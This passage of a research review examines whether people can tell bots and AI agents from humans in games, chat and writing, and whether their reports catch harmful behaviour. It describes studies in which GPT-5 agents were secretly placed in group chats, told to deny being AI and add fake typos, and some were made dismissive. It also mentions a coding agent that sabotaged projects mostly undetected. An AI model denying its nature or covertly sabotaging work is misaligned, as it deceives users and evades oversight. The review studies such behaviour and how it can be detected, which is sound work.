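Judges were roughly as confident about the new agent, where they were guessing, as about one of the older agents, which most of them identified correctly. Familiarity with games did not measurably affect their accuracy.

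### Playing, watching and visible faults

Like BotPrize's spectators, the viewers in the navigation study could give the game their full attention, and they had the further advantage of being able to pause and replay the clips. The camera angle may also matter. Świechowski and Ślęzak cite a study in which people judged bots more accurately from a third-person view than from a first-person view.

Viewers can struggle to recognise even a simple bot. In *Identification of Play Styles in Universal Fighting Engine*, Yuda, Kamei and colleagues (2021) showed 14 people four one- to three-minute clips from a one-on-one fighting game with a rule-based built-in AI. For each fighter, viewers could answer "human", "AI" or "not sure". They labelled the AI fighters "AI" a third of the time and the human fighters "AI" 41% of the time.

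| What people judged | Playing or watching | Bots called bots | Humans called bots | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Korona:Nemesis*, random bots | Playing | 67% | 13% | 1.6 |
| *Korona:Nemesis*, copies of players | Playing | 15% | 13% | 0.1 |
| *World of Warships*, experienced group | Playing | 4 of 8 | 0 of 7 | Too few cases |
| *World of Warships*, casual group | Playing | 4 of 7 | 5 of 8 | Too few cases |
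| Navigation, older agents | Watching | Chose between two videos | Chose between two videos | 1.4 |
| Navigation, new agent | Watching | Chose between two videos | Chose between two videos | 0 |
| Fighting game, rule-based AI | Watching | 33% | 41% | −0.2 |

None of these studies showed the same bots to both players and viewers, so the table doesn't show which group is better at recognising them. Both groups sometimes did well and sometimes did no better than guessing, and the particular bot seems to have mattered more than whether people were playing.

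A bot's simplicity also doesn't determine whether people recognise it. Players recognised the random bots in *Korona:Nemesis*, but viewers failed to recognise the fighting-game AI, although both were crude by the standards of machine learning. Świechowski and Ślęzak argue that nobody could tell a bot from a human in plain rock-paper-scissors, because choosing at random is a good strategy. *Korona:Nemesis* adds projectiles that everyone can see coming, and a bot choosing at random will often fail to respond to them sensibly, which may be why players noticed. The fighting-game AI, by contrast, did react to its opponent.

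The cues also don't carry over from one game to the next. Yuda and colleagues discussed further clips with three people who had played fighting games weekly for years. They scored 8, 6 and 2 out of 10. The highest scorer associated the AI with "nice", smooth movement, but people who held that belief in the navigation study tended to score poorly.

A computer with access to the game's data can do better. Świechowski and Ślęzak trained a neural network to tell bots from humans in a tactical war game, and it reached an F1 score of 0.92. F1 combines the share of bots the network catches with the share of its bot labels that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

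### Newer agents in chess and chat

All of these bots predate current AI models. A more recent chess experiment shows a similar gap between more and less humanlike play. In *Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) connected a language model to a strong chess engine in two ways. One version received only a written summary of the engine's assessment, such as its preferred moves. The other also received the engine's internal representation of the position, converted into a form the language model could process.

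Twelve skilled players, with Elo ratings of at least 1700, played against both versions. They identified the version with written summaries as a bot in 72% of trials and the version without them in 39%. These percentages would be easier to interpret if we also knew how often the same players called human opponents bots, but the gap between the versions is large. Harini and colleagues attribute it to the written summaries, which made the bot's choice of moves more regular. In their tests, the version with summaries mostly followed the engine's top recommendation, whatever the task. When imitating human players, the version without summaries often consulted the engine but didn't follow its recommendation, and under time pressure it made the same blunders that people make. These errors helped it pass as human, as errors had also helped the BotPrize entrant AMIS.

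Bots can be much easier to detect in conversation, because people can ask questions. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues had American middle-school students play a game called DoppelBot. Three students chatted under code names with three AI impostors, each of which imitated one of the students. In each round, the students chatted for 100 seconds and then voted on whom to eliminate. The impostors ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

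On the first day, 79% of the votes went to an AI, and on the second, 87%. High scores are easy in this game, however, because half the participants were AIs and everyone knew it. A random vote for one of the other five would go to an AI 60% of the time. Each student could also immediately recognise the impostor claiming to be them. The improvement between the days could be chance (p = 0.10), but it came even though the impostors had more personal information on the second day and sounded more like the students.

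The students had changed their methods. Questions and remarks that exploited what the AI could not know rose from 3% of messages to 15%. One student asked what colour the wall was. Another asked how many people were in the chat, and the AI answered six, although the students knew that only three were human. A better model would probably not be caught by the second question, but it still couldn't see the wall. The students also coordinated their votes more and wrote far fewer irrelevant messages.

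Strangers online have no shared surroundings to draw on. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which more than 1.5 million people held two-minute anonymous chats and then guessed whether their partner was human. They were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when the partner was a bot. Like the students, they knew they were supposed to be looking for bots. The newer evidence therefore supports the older finding for agents that people can judge only by their moves. In conversation, detection depends a good deal on whether people share knowledge that the AI lacks and think to use it.

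A study of game levels is more directly relevant to harm. Bazzaz and Cooper (2026) asked players whether a person or an AI had made the levels they played. In one level, an enemy stood right beside the starting point, so the game could end almost immediately. One player thought a human had made it, because "it feels like the level was created to troll others". Another was sure that no human would program a game that way. Both had noticed the same flaw, which a developer could fix without knowing whether a person or an AI had made the level.

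## French experiments with skilled judges, novices and report forms

Asking players to judge one another changes how they play. At BotPrize, for example, people stood on rooftops watching opponents they would normally have shot. Even, Bosser and Buche (2021) tried to avoid this in three experiments with *Unreal Tournament 2004*, described in *Assessing the Believability of Computer Players in Video Games*. They first tried to hide the study's purpose. When that failed, they looked at which judges were good at spotting bots. Finally, they had players report suspicious behaviour during ordinary matches, which is much closer to what users of a real service do.

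### Hiding the purpose

Sixteen engineering students took part in groups of four. They knew only that the experiment was about video games and that they should kill their opponent as often as possible while dying as rarely as possible. Each student played eight one-on-one matches, five against different bots and three against the other members of their group.

After every match, the students filled in a ten-question form. Eight questions were about the map, the music and the length of the match. Two were about the opponent, including whether a human or a computer program had controlled it. Even and colleagues hoped the other questions would stop the students from concentrating on their opponents.

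It didn't work. At the end, 11 of the 16 students guessed that the experiment was about evaluating their opponents or AI, and five said they had changed how they played. This isn't very surprising, since they were asked the same question about their opponent after every match. Some of the 11 may have guessed the purpose only when the final questionnaire asked about it, and some of the five may have changed tactics because they were still learning the game. Even and colleagues nevertheless considered the attempt a clear failure. They did not report how well these students recognised bots.

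Knowing what to look for can matter a great deal. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 recent studies of whether people can recognise AI-generated content. In one study of 21 women, those who knew in advance that their conversation partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know, which is about what guessing would achieve.

### Sixty AI researchers as judges

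Even and colleagues suspected that the students had guessed the form's real purpose because they knew games too well to ignore their opponents. So they next studied the effect of expertise, and no longer hid what they were studying. At a French AI conference, they ran a contest called BotContest, with three finalist bots and 60 jurors from the French AI research community.

Each judge played four matches, one against each bot and one against another judge, without knowing how many opponents would be bots. A match ended after ten kills or five minutes, whichever came first. A shorter match would have hidden a problem seen in the qualifying stage, where some bots began to repeat themselves after three minutes, going back and forth or always taking the same path.

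A player's score rose with every "human" verdict and fell with every "bot" verdict, so zero means an even split. Humans averaged 0.38. The bots scored −0.19 (A Human Guy), −0.29 (Communauté de Nao) and −0.33 (AOP). These scores imply that the judges recognised bots about 64% of the time and mistook humans for bots about 31% of the time. Their d′ was therefore about 0.8, so working in AI research evidently did not make them especially good at telling bots from humans. The d′ in BotPrize 2010 was about the same, though the bots and rules were different.

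The ten best judges were right about all four opponents, and the ten worst were wrong about at least three. Four matches are too few to establish that these judges differed in skill. If all 60 judges had been equally good, with the jury's overall accuracy of about 65%, ten or eleven of them would have been right all four times by luck, and about eight would have been wrong at least three times.

Even and colleagues compared the gaming habits of these groups. The best judges tended to play every day and the worst tended never to play, but this link was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). The devices they played on made no difference. The kinds of game they played were significantly linked to how well they judged (p = 0.024). The best judges favoured shooters, adventure games and action games, while the worst favoured sports, racing and management games, or massively multiplayer online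 role-playing games.

This result is less solid than it looks from the p-value. The researchers examined four habits, and if none of them mattered, they would still have had roughly a one in ten chance of finding at least one link this strong. The top and bottom groups also had only ten people each, spread over about a dozen kinds of game, so many combinations must have contained very few answers. The chi-square test that Even and colleagues used is unreliable with such small counts.

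The fourth habit was whom the judges usually played with:

| Usually plays | Ten best judges | Forty in between | Ten worst judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| With bots | 60% | 33% | 40% |
| With strangers online | 70% | 28% | 40% |
| With friends or family online | 70% | 48% | 70% |
| With people in the same room | 90% | 48% | 40% |

The best judges had played with the widest variety of opponents, which could plausibly have taught them what human play looks like. But the worst judges were slightly more likely than the middle group to play with bots or strangers, and in a group of ten, each person accounts for ten percentage points.

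The novices' reactions are better evidence that experience matters. Some judges had never played this kind of game and struggled to move around even after a training match. They were startled when opponents jumped with nothing to jump over. Experienced players do this all the time, because a jumping target is harder to hit in the head. At BotPrize, constant jumping had exposed the malfunctioning "hoppy bot". A beginner who doesn't know how much jumping is normal can't tell a fault like that from good tactics.

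### Which kind of experience helps

The best evidence that experience can help comes from written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025, *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*) paid people to read 60 articles, half written by humans and half by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Four readers who rarely or never used such models, or did not use them for writing, flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-written. Five readers who often used them for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones. These rates give a d′ of roughly 0.1 for the first group and 3.2 for the second.

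Russell and colleagues tested only nine people, but how they recruited the second group makes the result more convincing. After one reader in the first group did almost perfectly, they recruited four more with a similar background, and all four also did well. None of them received training or feedback. Confidence was a poor guide to whose judgments to trust, because the inexperienced readers were nearly as confident as the experienced ones (4.0 compared with 4.4 on a five-point scale).

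The two groups looked at similar features, but inexperienced readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while experienced readers knew which words the models overused. Inexperienced readers also expected humans to write more grammatically than AI, when the opposite is true.

Knowledge of the signs of AI writing can go out of date. One of the five experienced readers, who relied heavily on informality as a sign of a human writer, caught 87% of the GPT-4o articles but only 17% of those by a newer model, o1-pro, and none of those o1-pro wrote when the researchers had instructed it to sound more human. The five readers' majority vote was still correct for every article in that last set, because the others relied on different signs.

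People can know a subject well without knowing how AI output differs from human work. In the studies that Ramos reviewed, experienced surgeons correctly identified the authorship of manuscripts in their own field only 54% of the time, and members of a medical school's admissions committee did so for personal statements 56% of the time. But two people who rate applicants to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy.

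How much experience helps people judge behavior in games may depend on what they are judging. Milani and colleagues found that familiarity with games did not help people judge videos of a character walking to a target, and suspected this was because everybody knows how people move. They expected familiarity to matter more in a full game, where a judge has to know what players normally do. The French novices' surprise fits that explanation.

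Training for the specific task may help where general experience does not. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) found that such training helped analysts. It also cites earlier work in which mental flexibility explained differences between people better than occupation did.

All these studies test identity detection, but expertise does not guarantee harm detection either. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), 94% of the software developers working with an AI coding agent failed to detect that it was sabotaging their project.

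### Reporting cheaters instead of judging bots

For their third experiment, Even and colleagues borrowed an idea from commercial games, which let players report misconduct. They recruited 17 people through advertisements around the city. Ten considered themselves amateurs at video games, three novices and four experts.

The participants played four five-minute free-for-all matches in groups of four. Seven participants played only against humans. The other ten each faced one human and two bots, A Human Guy and AOP, which had placed first and third in BotContest.

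Nobody asked the players to look for bots. Even and colleagues said that they were studying report forms and that some participants might have access to a cheat. In fact, nobody did. The players were to reach 30 points as fast as possible and use the form whenever they saw suspicious behaviour. The form was on a web page beside the game, so reporting meant switching windows in the middle of a fast match. It offered seven reasons:

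- exploiting a bug
- automatic aiming and shooting
- altering the walls (a common way to see through them)
- using bots
- increased resistance to damage
- increased weapon damage
- other

After the last match, a questionnaire asked how many of their three opponents had been bots.

| | Players who met two bots | Players who met no bots |
|---|---|---|
| Number of players | 10 | 7 |
| Reports per player | 2.7 | 1.0 |
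| Reports per bot faced | 1.15 | none to report |
| Reports per human faced | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Bots they thought they had met | 0.6 | 0.71 |

Players who met bots filed almost three times as many reports, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). Of their reports, 85.2% named a bot, which works out to 23 of 27. Bots drew more than five times as many reports as humans, as Even and colleagues point out, but there were also twice as many bots to report. Someone choosing opponents at random would have named a bot 67% of the time, or in 18 of the 27 reports. Per opponent faced, bots drew a little under three times as many reports as humans.

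If the 27 reports were independent, random choice would produce 23 or more against bots about 3% of the time. But ten people filed them and could report the same opponent again in a later match, so the reports weren't independent. One or two players who strongly suspected one bot could account for much of the excess.

Players reported human opponents at about the same rate whether or not there were bots in the match, so nearly all the extra reports were about the bots. This makes the result somewhat more believable, because if the first group had simply contained more people who liked to complain, they would have reported humans more often too.

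The same players could not tell how many bots they had met. Those who had faced two guessed 0.6 on average, and those who had faced none guessed 0.71. A sample of 17 people is too small to rule out a slight tendency to guess higher after facing bots, but if players had generally noticed both bots, the difference would have been obvious.

### Why the reports and the verdicts disagreed

Players could notice that an opponent behaved oddly and report it without realising that it was a bot, just as Ines reported Juno but thought it was a bored teenager. Of the roughly 14 reports against A Human Guy, only three gave "using bots" as the reason. Four complained of automatic aiming, three of altered walls and three of increased resistance to damage. Even and colleagues suggest that the bot may have been so good at collecting health points that it seemed unusually hard to kill.

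This suggests that reports of odd behaviour may contain information missing from people's explicit verdicts. A player only has to notice something strange and remember who did it to report an opponent, but answering the question about bots also requires explaining what was strange, and the player may choose the wrong explanation.

The cover story probably widened the gap. Even and colleagues had told the players that some people might be cheating, so they had a ready explanation for anything odd a bot did. Without that suggestion, they might have concluded that some opponents were bots, or might not have bothered to report anything. The seven players who met only humans also filed about seven reports in total, although nobody had access to a cheat. People who haven't just been warned about cheaters would probably be less suspicious.

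The two measures are also hard to compare. Players named individual opponents in their reports but gave only a total number of bots in the questionnaire, so a player who suspected the right opponent but was unsure about the others could not say so there. Players also filed reports during the matches but answered the questionnaire afterwards, when they may have forgotten some of what they saw.

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about detecting lies. Sporer and Ulatowska (2021), in *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection*, distinguish between asking people directly whether someone is lying and asking for an impression, such as whether the speaker seems to be thinking hard. Some studies have found the indirect questions more accurate, but the results are inconsistent. Levine (2019), in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection*, finds the evidence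 unconvincing, partly because studies compare outcomes measured in different ways. The same objection applies to comparing the number of reports with a guess at the number of bots. A better experiment would ask players for a verdict on each opponent and calculate d′ separately for the verdicts and the reports.

Among players who met bots, those who filed more reports also rated the bots as less believable (a correlation of −0.69), which Even and colleagues took as further evidence that reports measure how humanlike a bot seems. But the correlation was about as strong (−0.74) among players who had met no bots and were rating opponents that did not exist. Some people may be more suspicious than others, and so file more reports and give lower ratings.

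Even and colleagues did not measure whether the bots made the matches worse, so it is also unclear whether the reports had anything to do with harm. Players might well suspect any opponent who keeps winning of automatic aiming or resistance to damage, so some of the reports may reflect frustration with a strong opponent. Nearly all the reasons on the form were types of cheating. A bot that spoiled a team game by arriving late and wandering off would fit only "other", which nobody used. Some commercial games do list poor teamwork as a reason.

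The reports would also be much less accurate in a game with few bots. If only 2% of opponents were bots and players reported bots and humans at the same rates as in this experiment, only about 6% of the reports would be against bots.

### Why the contest winner drew the most reports

A Human Guy won BotContest but drew about twice as many reports as AOP, which came last of the three finalists (1.4 per player compared with 0.7). Even and colleagues were not surprised. A Human Guy imitates the player in front of it, as MirrorBot did. This works best on a judge who has stopped fighting to investigate, and who may take the bot for another judge or for someone trying to communicate. AOP's makers designed it to play the game normally, so removing the judging put it at less of a disadvantage.

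This explanation is plausible, but the difference in reports may not be real. It was not statistically significant (p = 0.202), and the published figures for the two bots are slightly inconsistent. The contest was also close, with A Human Guy leading AOP by about four of the 60 judges.

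## Hidden AI teammates in a group chat

The French researchers recorded which opponents players found odd, but not whether those opponents spoiled the match. In an experiment described in *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration*, researchers at Tsinghua University, Monash University and elsewhere put AI agents into small discussion groups without telling the human members, and instructed some of the agents to be difficult. Afterwards they both assessed how the discussions had gone and asked people which teammates had been AI.

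They recruited adults in August and September 2025 through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. After exclusions, 905 people remained, in 572 groups of three. Each person did a task alone, discussed it by text with two teammates for ten minutes, and then did it again alone. Every group got one of three tasks:

- ranking twelve salvaged items by their usefulness after a plane crash in winter woods, with an expert ranking as the answer key
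- deciding whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians
- inventing the plot of a film about artificial general intelligence

Each group contained three humans, two humans and one AI, or one human and two AIs. Everyone appeared in the chat as Kevin, Stuart or Bob. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which covers the survival task, reports that participants were told only that they would be working with two other "students". They therefore had more reason than most people online to assume their teammates were human.

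### How the agents behaved

The agents in the survival task ran on GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, and the others presumably did too. Their shared basic instructions told them to write casually, keep messages under about twenty words, sometimes skip capital letters, make small mistakes in about 30% of messages, and never use em dashes. If anyone asked whether they were an AI, they were to casually deny it with something like "lol, nope, just me here".

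The rest of the instructions depended on the persona. Supportive agents praised ideas, asked for other people's views and helped the group agree. Contrarian agents challenged suggestions and interrupted when a consensus was forming. The researchers describe both personas as constructive, but the contrarian prompt also asked for messages that were "blunt, abrupt, mildly dismissive" and occasionally annoyed ("whatever"), so the experiment can't separate the effects of disagreement from those of rudeness.

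One contrarian message from the survival task begins, "Nah, the lighter has no fluid. Doesn't work." The experts rank the lighter first of the twelve items because its spark can still start a fire.

Timing could easily have given the agents away, so the researchers made it irregular. Each agent checked the chat every 25 seconds, give or take a quarter of that, and had a 50% chance of posting each time, which averages roughly twelve messages in ten minutes. An agent could not post more than three messages in a row, and if two agents tried to post at once, one waited ten seconds. Both personas followed the same schedule, so any difference in their effects must come from what they wrote rather than how often.

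### Who recognised the AI

At the end, participants said whether each teammate was human or AI, or that they were not sure. The researchers could match 871 people's answers to the right teammates, which gave 1,742 judgments.

| The teammate was | Called AI | Called human | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI (855 judgments) | 30.8% | 52.4% | 16.8% |
| A human (887 judgments) | 27.6% | 55.8% | 16.6% |

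Sensitivity (d′) is z(0.308) − z(0.276), or about 0.09, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Excluding the "not sure" answers, which were 16.7% of the total, raises it only to about 0.10. Accusations were correct 52% of the time, but 49% of the teammates were AIs, so picking at random would have been almost as accurate.

Two of the three tasks were about AI, which might have led people to suspect that a teammate was an AI, but recognition did not differ reliably between tasks.

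*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the same team's reanalysis of these data, not a replication. It covers 786 of the 905 people, apparently leaving out those who had one AI teammate of each kind. In groups of two humans and one AI, d′ was 0.02 when the AI was contrarian and −0.07 when it was supportive, so being contrarian did not reveal which teammate was an AI.

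The reanalysis helps explain why people did so badly. Participants who called a teammate an AI tended to cite fast replies, repetition, a scripted manner or disagreement. They were also slightly more likely to accuse teammates who replied quickly. But in the data as a whole, slower replies were associated with being an AI after controlling for other features, and in groups of two humans and one AI, speed did not distinguish the AI from the humans. Participants also tended to trust teammates with a conversational style, although the AIs scored higher than the humans on the study's measure of that style.

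A simple statistical model did far better with the same conversations. It used ten measurements of each member's messages, such as the variety of vocabulary and the share of small words like "the" and "of". In 149 groups with one AI, it correctly identified the AI 95.3% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. Removing the timing measurements made no real difference.

That comparison is a little unfair to the participants. Unlike them, the model had learned from other groups with the same agents and was tested on the assumption that exactly one member of each group was an AI. A model fitted to these two prompts might also do much worse with agents that write differently. Still, the text contained clues that people did not use.

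Yan and colleagues also looked for people who were unusually good at recognising AI and found no sign of them, but each person made only two judgments, far too few to identify an expert. Better evidence comes from the 349 participants who took an AI literacy test. Their scores had almost no relation to how well they recognised AI (a correlation of 0.08). These participants were reading short chat messages while trying to finish a task, whereas the frequent ChatGPT users who were so good at spotting AI-written articles read whole articles and knew what they were looking for.

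### The Balanced Detection Index

The researchers wanted to know whether the agents affected people who recognised them differently from people who did not. For this they needed a detection score for each participant, and they devised one called the Balanced Detection Index. Leaving aside a small adjustment, it is:

index = share of AI teammates called AI + share of human teammates called human − 1

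The researchers describe zero as chance level. That would be correct if people could answer only "human" or "AI", but they could also answer "not sure", which the index counts as a mistake.

Suppose somebody can't tell AIs from humans at all and answers "not sure" with probability u. The shares of teammates they call AI and human add up to 1 − u. Subtracting 1 gives a chance level of −u, so somebody who picked among the three answers at random would score −0.33 on average.

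For all participants together, the index is 0.308 + 0.558 − 1, or about −0.13. This is very slightly better than chance, which was about −0.17 rather than 0 because 16.7% of the answers were "not sure". The result is consistent with the d′ of 0.09.

The adjustment causes a bigger problem. In an all-human group there are no AI teammates, so the first share would mean dividing by zero. To avoid this, the researchers added 0.5 to each number of correct answers and 1 to each number of teammates. With so few teammates, these additions matter a great deal:

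- For someone with one AI and one human teammate, the only possible scores are −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Answering "not sure" twice gives −0.5, the same as being wrong twice.
- In an all-human group, the best score goes to anyone who calls both teammates human, however little thought they gave it.
- With two AI teammates, the best score goes to anyone who accuses both.

About 60% of participants were in all-human groups or had two AI teammates. For them, the index mostly reflects response bias, meaning how ready they were to accuse a teammate of being an AI. One appendix describes the index as a measure of depressive symptoms, apparently confusing it with the Beck Depression Inventory, which has the same initials.

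### What one contrarian agent did

The researchers measured teamwork quality in three ways. Participants rated seven statements, such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team," in a questionnaire on psychological safety, which is how free people feel to speak up and make mistakes in a group. They rated their satisfaction with the teamwork in a second questionnaire. Two raters who did not know which groups contained an AI scored the transcripts for the ideas people shared, how well members engaged with one another and how much progress they made.

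In the film task, adding one contrarian agent to two humans lowered psychological safety by 0.67 standard deviations and discussion quality by 0.86, compared with groups of three humans. Both drops remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The median psychological safety score, on a scale from 7 to 49, was 35 for participants with a contrarian agent and about 40 for those with a supportive one.

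*The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* presents these figures as the effect of contrarian agents in general, but they apply only to the film task. The appendices give the averages for the other tasks, where one contrarian agent did much less damage. The table shows, in standard deviations, how groups with one contrarian agent differed from all-human groups.

| Task | Psychological safety | Discussion quality | Satisfaction | Individual improvement |
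|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film plot | −0.67 | −0.86 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
| Self-driving car | −0.07 | −0.12 | −0.11 | −0.02 |
| Survival ranking | −0.31 | −0.04 | −0.08 | +0.85 |

Safety and discussion quality each fell by about a third of a standard deviation on average across the three tasks, so there was probably some harm overall. Most of it came from the film task. People inventing a story have to build on each other's suggestions, so a teammate who keeps dismissing those suggestions may do more damage than in a debate, where people expect some disagreement.

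Two contrarian agents affected safety more consistently. The one human in the group felt less safe in all three tasks, by 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations.

Part of the fall in discussion quality comes from how it was scored. The raters scored whole transcripts, including the agent's messages, and their scoring guide gives the lowest mark for engagement when members ignore or dismiss ideas. The contrarian prompt told the agent to dismiss ideas, so its messages could lower the score directly. The psychological safety scores are better evidence of harm because only the humans filled in that questionnaire.

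### Would a satisfaction survey have caught it?

Satisfaction fell by 0.41, which was not significant after correction (p = 0.63), but people felt considerably less safe. A company that relied on a satisfaction survey could therefore have missed the problem.

Satisfaction may still have fallen. The p-value was 0.035 before correction, and the data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from almost zero to about 0.8. The questionnaire may also not have been sensitive enough to detect a bad ten minutes. Average answers were above 4 out of 5 on every statement, and some, such as "Online teamwork promotes creativity", were about teamwork in general.

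A separate analysis of the film task did find a fall in satisfaction. In *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human–AI Collaboration*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) studied 224 university students in 97 groups, each with at most one AI. Contrarian agents reduced satisfaction and psychological safety without making the students' work more creative. The same team used the same set-up, possibly with many of the same participants, so this isn't independent confirmation. But it suggests that the choice of analysis can affect whether a survey detects this kind of harm.

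### Affected without knowing?

The researchers call the gap between being influenced by an AI and being aware of it the "social blindspot". They added the detection index to their statistical model to show that the harm did not depend on recognising the agent, and the fall in safety in the film task stayed at 0.67. But the index is a poor measure of recognition, so controlling for it shows very little.

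They also tested whether the agents' effects varied with the index. The effects on safety and satisfaction did, which if anything counts against the claim that awareness made no difference. The follow-up comparisons don't help explain this result. They show a 38.8-point difference in safety between the supportive and contrarian groups in every task and at every level of detection. That cannot be right, because the scale runs from 7 to 49 and the two groups' medians in the film task were about five points apart. The figure looks like an average score that somebody mistook for a difference.

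Yan and colleagues report that in groups of two humans and one contrarian agent, 28% of people identified the agent as an AI. If only those people had felt less safe, their scores would have had to fall by more than two standard deviations to lower the average by 0.67. A drop that large seems unlikely after ten minutes of mild rudeness, so many people who had not identified the AI probably felt less safe too.

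It is less clear that knowing Bob was an AI would have protected them, because the study included no groups who knew this from the start. Such groups might have dismissed his remarks, or been just as uncomfortable and annoyed at having to work with him.

The researchers also didn't plant a human with the same contrarian instructions. People can find a teammate unpleasant without knowing whether it is an AI, and a rude person would probably have had much the same effect. If so, the harm came from the behavior and had little to do with the agent being an AI.

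### When the contrarian agent helped

In the survival task, people who worked with one contrarian agent improved their own rankings by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. If the discussion was meant to produce accurate rankings, the agent improved it.

Yan and colleagues found that contrarian agents in this task provoked more critical discussion, and that people learned more when they reasoned well, regardless of how much they said. The agents' arguments may therefore have helped. But the human-only groups in this task improved the least of any groups in the experiment, and every kind of group with an AI improved more, by 0.39 to 0.85. Groups with one contrarian agent improved by 0.46 more than groups with one supportive agent, but this difference was not significant after correction.

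Part of the benefit may therefore have come simply from having GPT-5 in the group. The survival exercise dates from at least the 1980s, so the expert ranking may well have been in the model's training data. The example message about the lighter shows that GPT-5 could also argue for the wrong answer.

The film task is a clearer case of degradation because people felt less safe without any benefit. In the survival task, whoever ran the discussion would have to decide whether better rankings were worth some discomfort.

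### What people noticed about their teammates

Yan and colleagues did not ask participants who had harmed the discussion, so they did not directly measure whether people could tell. But participants rated each teammate separately, and they clearly noticed differences. On a seven-point scale of how "conflictual" a teammate was, contrarian AIs averaged 4.25, humans 3.03 and supportive AIs 2.51. Participants also trusted contrarian AIs less than supportive ones (4.87 compared with 5.57).

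People rated the contrarian AIs about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher on conflict than the humans, which is roughly equivalent to a d′ of 0.7. When they had to say which teammates were AIs, their d′ was almost zero. As with the French report forms, people's reactions to behavior were more informative than their guesses about identity, so an overseer trying to find the contrarian agents would have learned much more by asking who was difficult than by asking who was the AI.

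An overseer would still need to interpret the ratings with care. A human who argued a lot would also get a high score, and the arguments may have been useful in the survival task. The researchers also asked for the ratings, so it is unclear how many participants would have complained unprompted about a teammate they knew for only ten minutes.

The contrarian agents also did not try to hide their behavior. Raters scored the supportive agents as less conflictual than the human teammates, and judged that groups with a supportive agent had better discussions in all three tasks. A supportive agent instructed to steer its group politely towards a bad answer would probably also have been rated an excellent teammate.

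## Five experiments on what biases people's judgments

People in the group chats could say which teammates were difficult, even though they could not tell which were AI. Such ratings are not a fully dependable warning, because people's judgments depend on how a teammate behaves and also on what they believe about the teammate, what they have heard about the game, whether they gained or lost, and whether they understood what their partner was doing. Five experiments, most of them small, each point to one such bias.

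### Blame by label

Owen blamed Raj for the lost match. If the company had announced that Juno was a bot, Owen might have blamed Juno instead, even if Juno had done nothing wrong. *Are artificial team-mates scapegoats in computer games* (Merritt, Tan and colleagues, 2011) studied this effect with 16 people who played variations of a team game. Some teammates were human and others were programs, and players were sometimes wrong about which was which. Their beliefs changed how they assigned credit and blame, and led them to misjudge their teammates' skill.

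The players seem to have favoured teammates they thought were human. *Closing the Gap* (Ong, 2014), a thesis from the same research group in Singapore, lists credit and blame among several areas where people respond more favourably to human teammates than to AI ones. The experiment was qualitative and had only 16 participants, so it gives little idea of how large the effect is.

Ong's own experiments separated the effect of the label from that of the behaviour more cleanly. He told students that one of their two teammates was a person joining over the network and the other was an AI, but both were the same program. Half the students played first with the teammate labelled human and half with the one labelled AI, so any overall difference in how they treated the two had to come from the label.

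In one of the games, players decided whether to sacrifice their teammate. When they could see the team's score, they protected a teammate labeled human more often than one labeled AI. When the score was hidden, the difference was no longer significant, although players still said the decision was harder with the teammate labeled human.

People's accounts of how they treated a teammate can also be wrong, so an evaluator who relies on a post-match questionnaire can be misled. In *Protecting artificial team-mates* (2012), 32 people played a cooperative game twice, once with a supposed human and once with an AI. They could protect their teammate by yelling at an enemy to draw its fire. Most said they had done this more for the human, but the game's logs showed the opposite.

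The AI label can also make people miss good behaviour. Hudson and Cairns (2014), in *Interrogating social presence in games with experiential vignettes*, cite a study in which players were more likely to overlook a risk a teammate took on their behalf if they thought the teammate was artificial. Users who give an AI little credit for helping but blame it heavily for mistakes will judge it to be worse than it is.

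However, people may judge an AI differently depending on how it is presented. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, Gall and Stanton had 31 people play a simplified air-traffic control game with artificial teammates. People blamed an agent less when it seemed human-like and had a low rank, so they might blame Juno less if it were called "Rookie Juno" than if it were called "Tactical AI Unit 5".

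### When the label spoils the game

Beliefs about a teammate can also change how much people enjoy playing. Wehbe (2017) deceived players about whether their teammates were human and then interviewed the players. They could not always tell whether a teammate was human, but they cared, and believing they were playing with people could improve the experience. They saw computer-controlled teammates as somewhat human but not as equals.

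The label alone could lead to complaints, as in the role-playing game where people preferred a supposedly human opponent. The match really would be worse for the players, but changing how the bot plays would not fix it.

The label can also change what people do. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes research in which people played five games for money. They cooperated less when they knew the other player's decisions came from ChatGPT. In one game, two hunters who cooperate can catch a stag, while each can safely catch a hare alone. People who expected the AI not to cooperate settled for the hare more often. ChatGPT in fact tended to make generous choices, and both sides ended up with less money.

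Comparing sessions with and without a known AI would show that the AI's presence made these games worse, but mostly because people defended themselves against selfishness that did not occur. To find out whether the agent was at fault, an evaluator would also have to look at its choices or compare it with another agent given the same label.

### An adaptive AI that did not exist

In *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, Denisova and Cairns (2015) tested whether people would experience a feature that was not there. They used *Don't Starve*, a survival game in which players gather materials, build tools and avoid monsters. The game generates a new random map each time.

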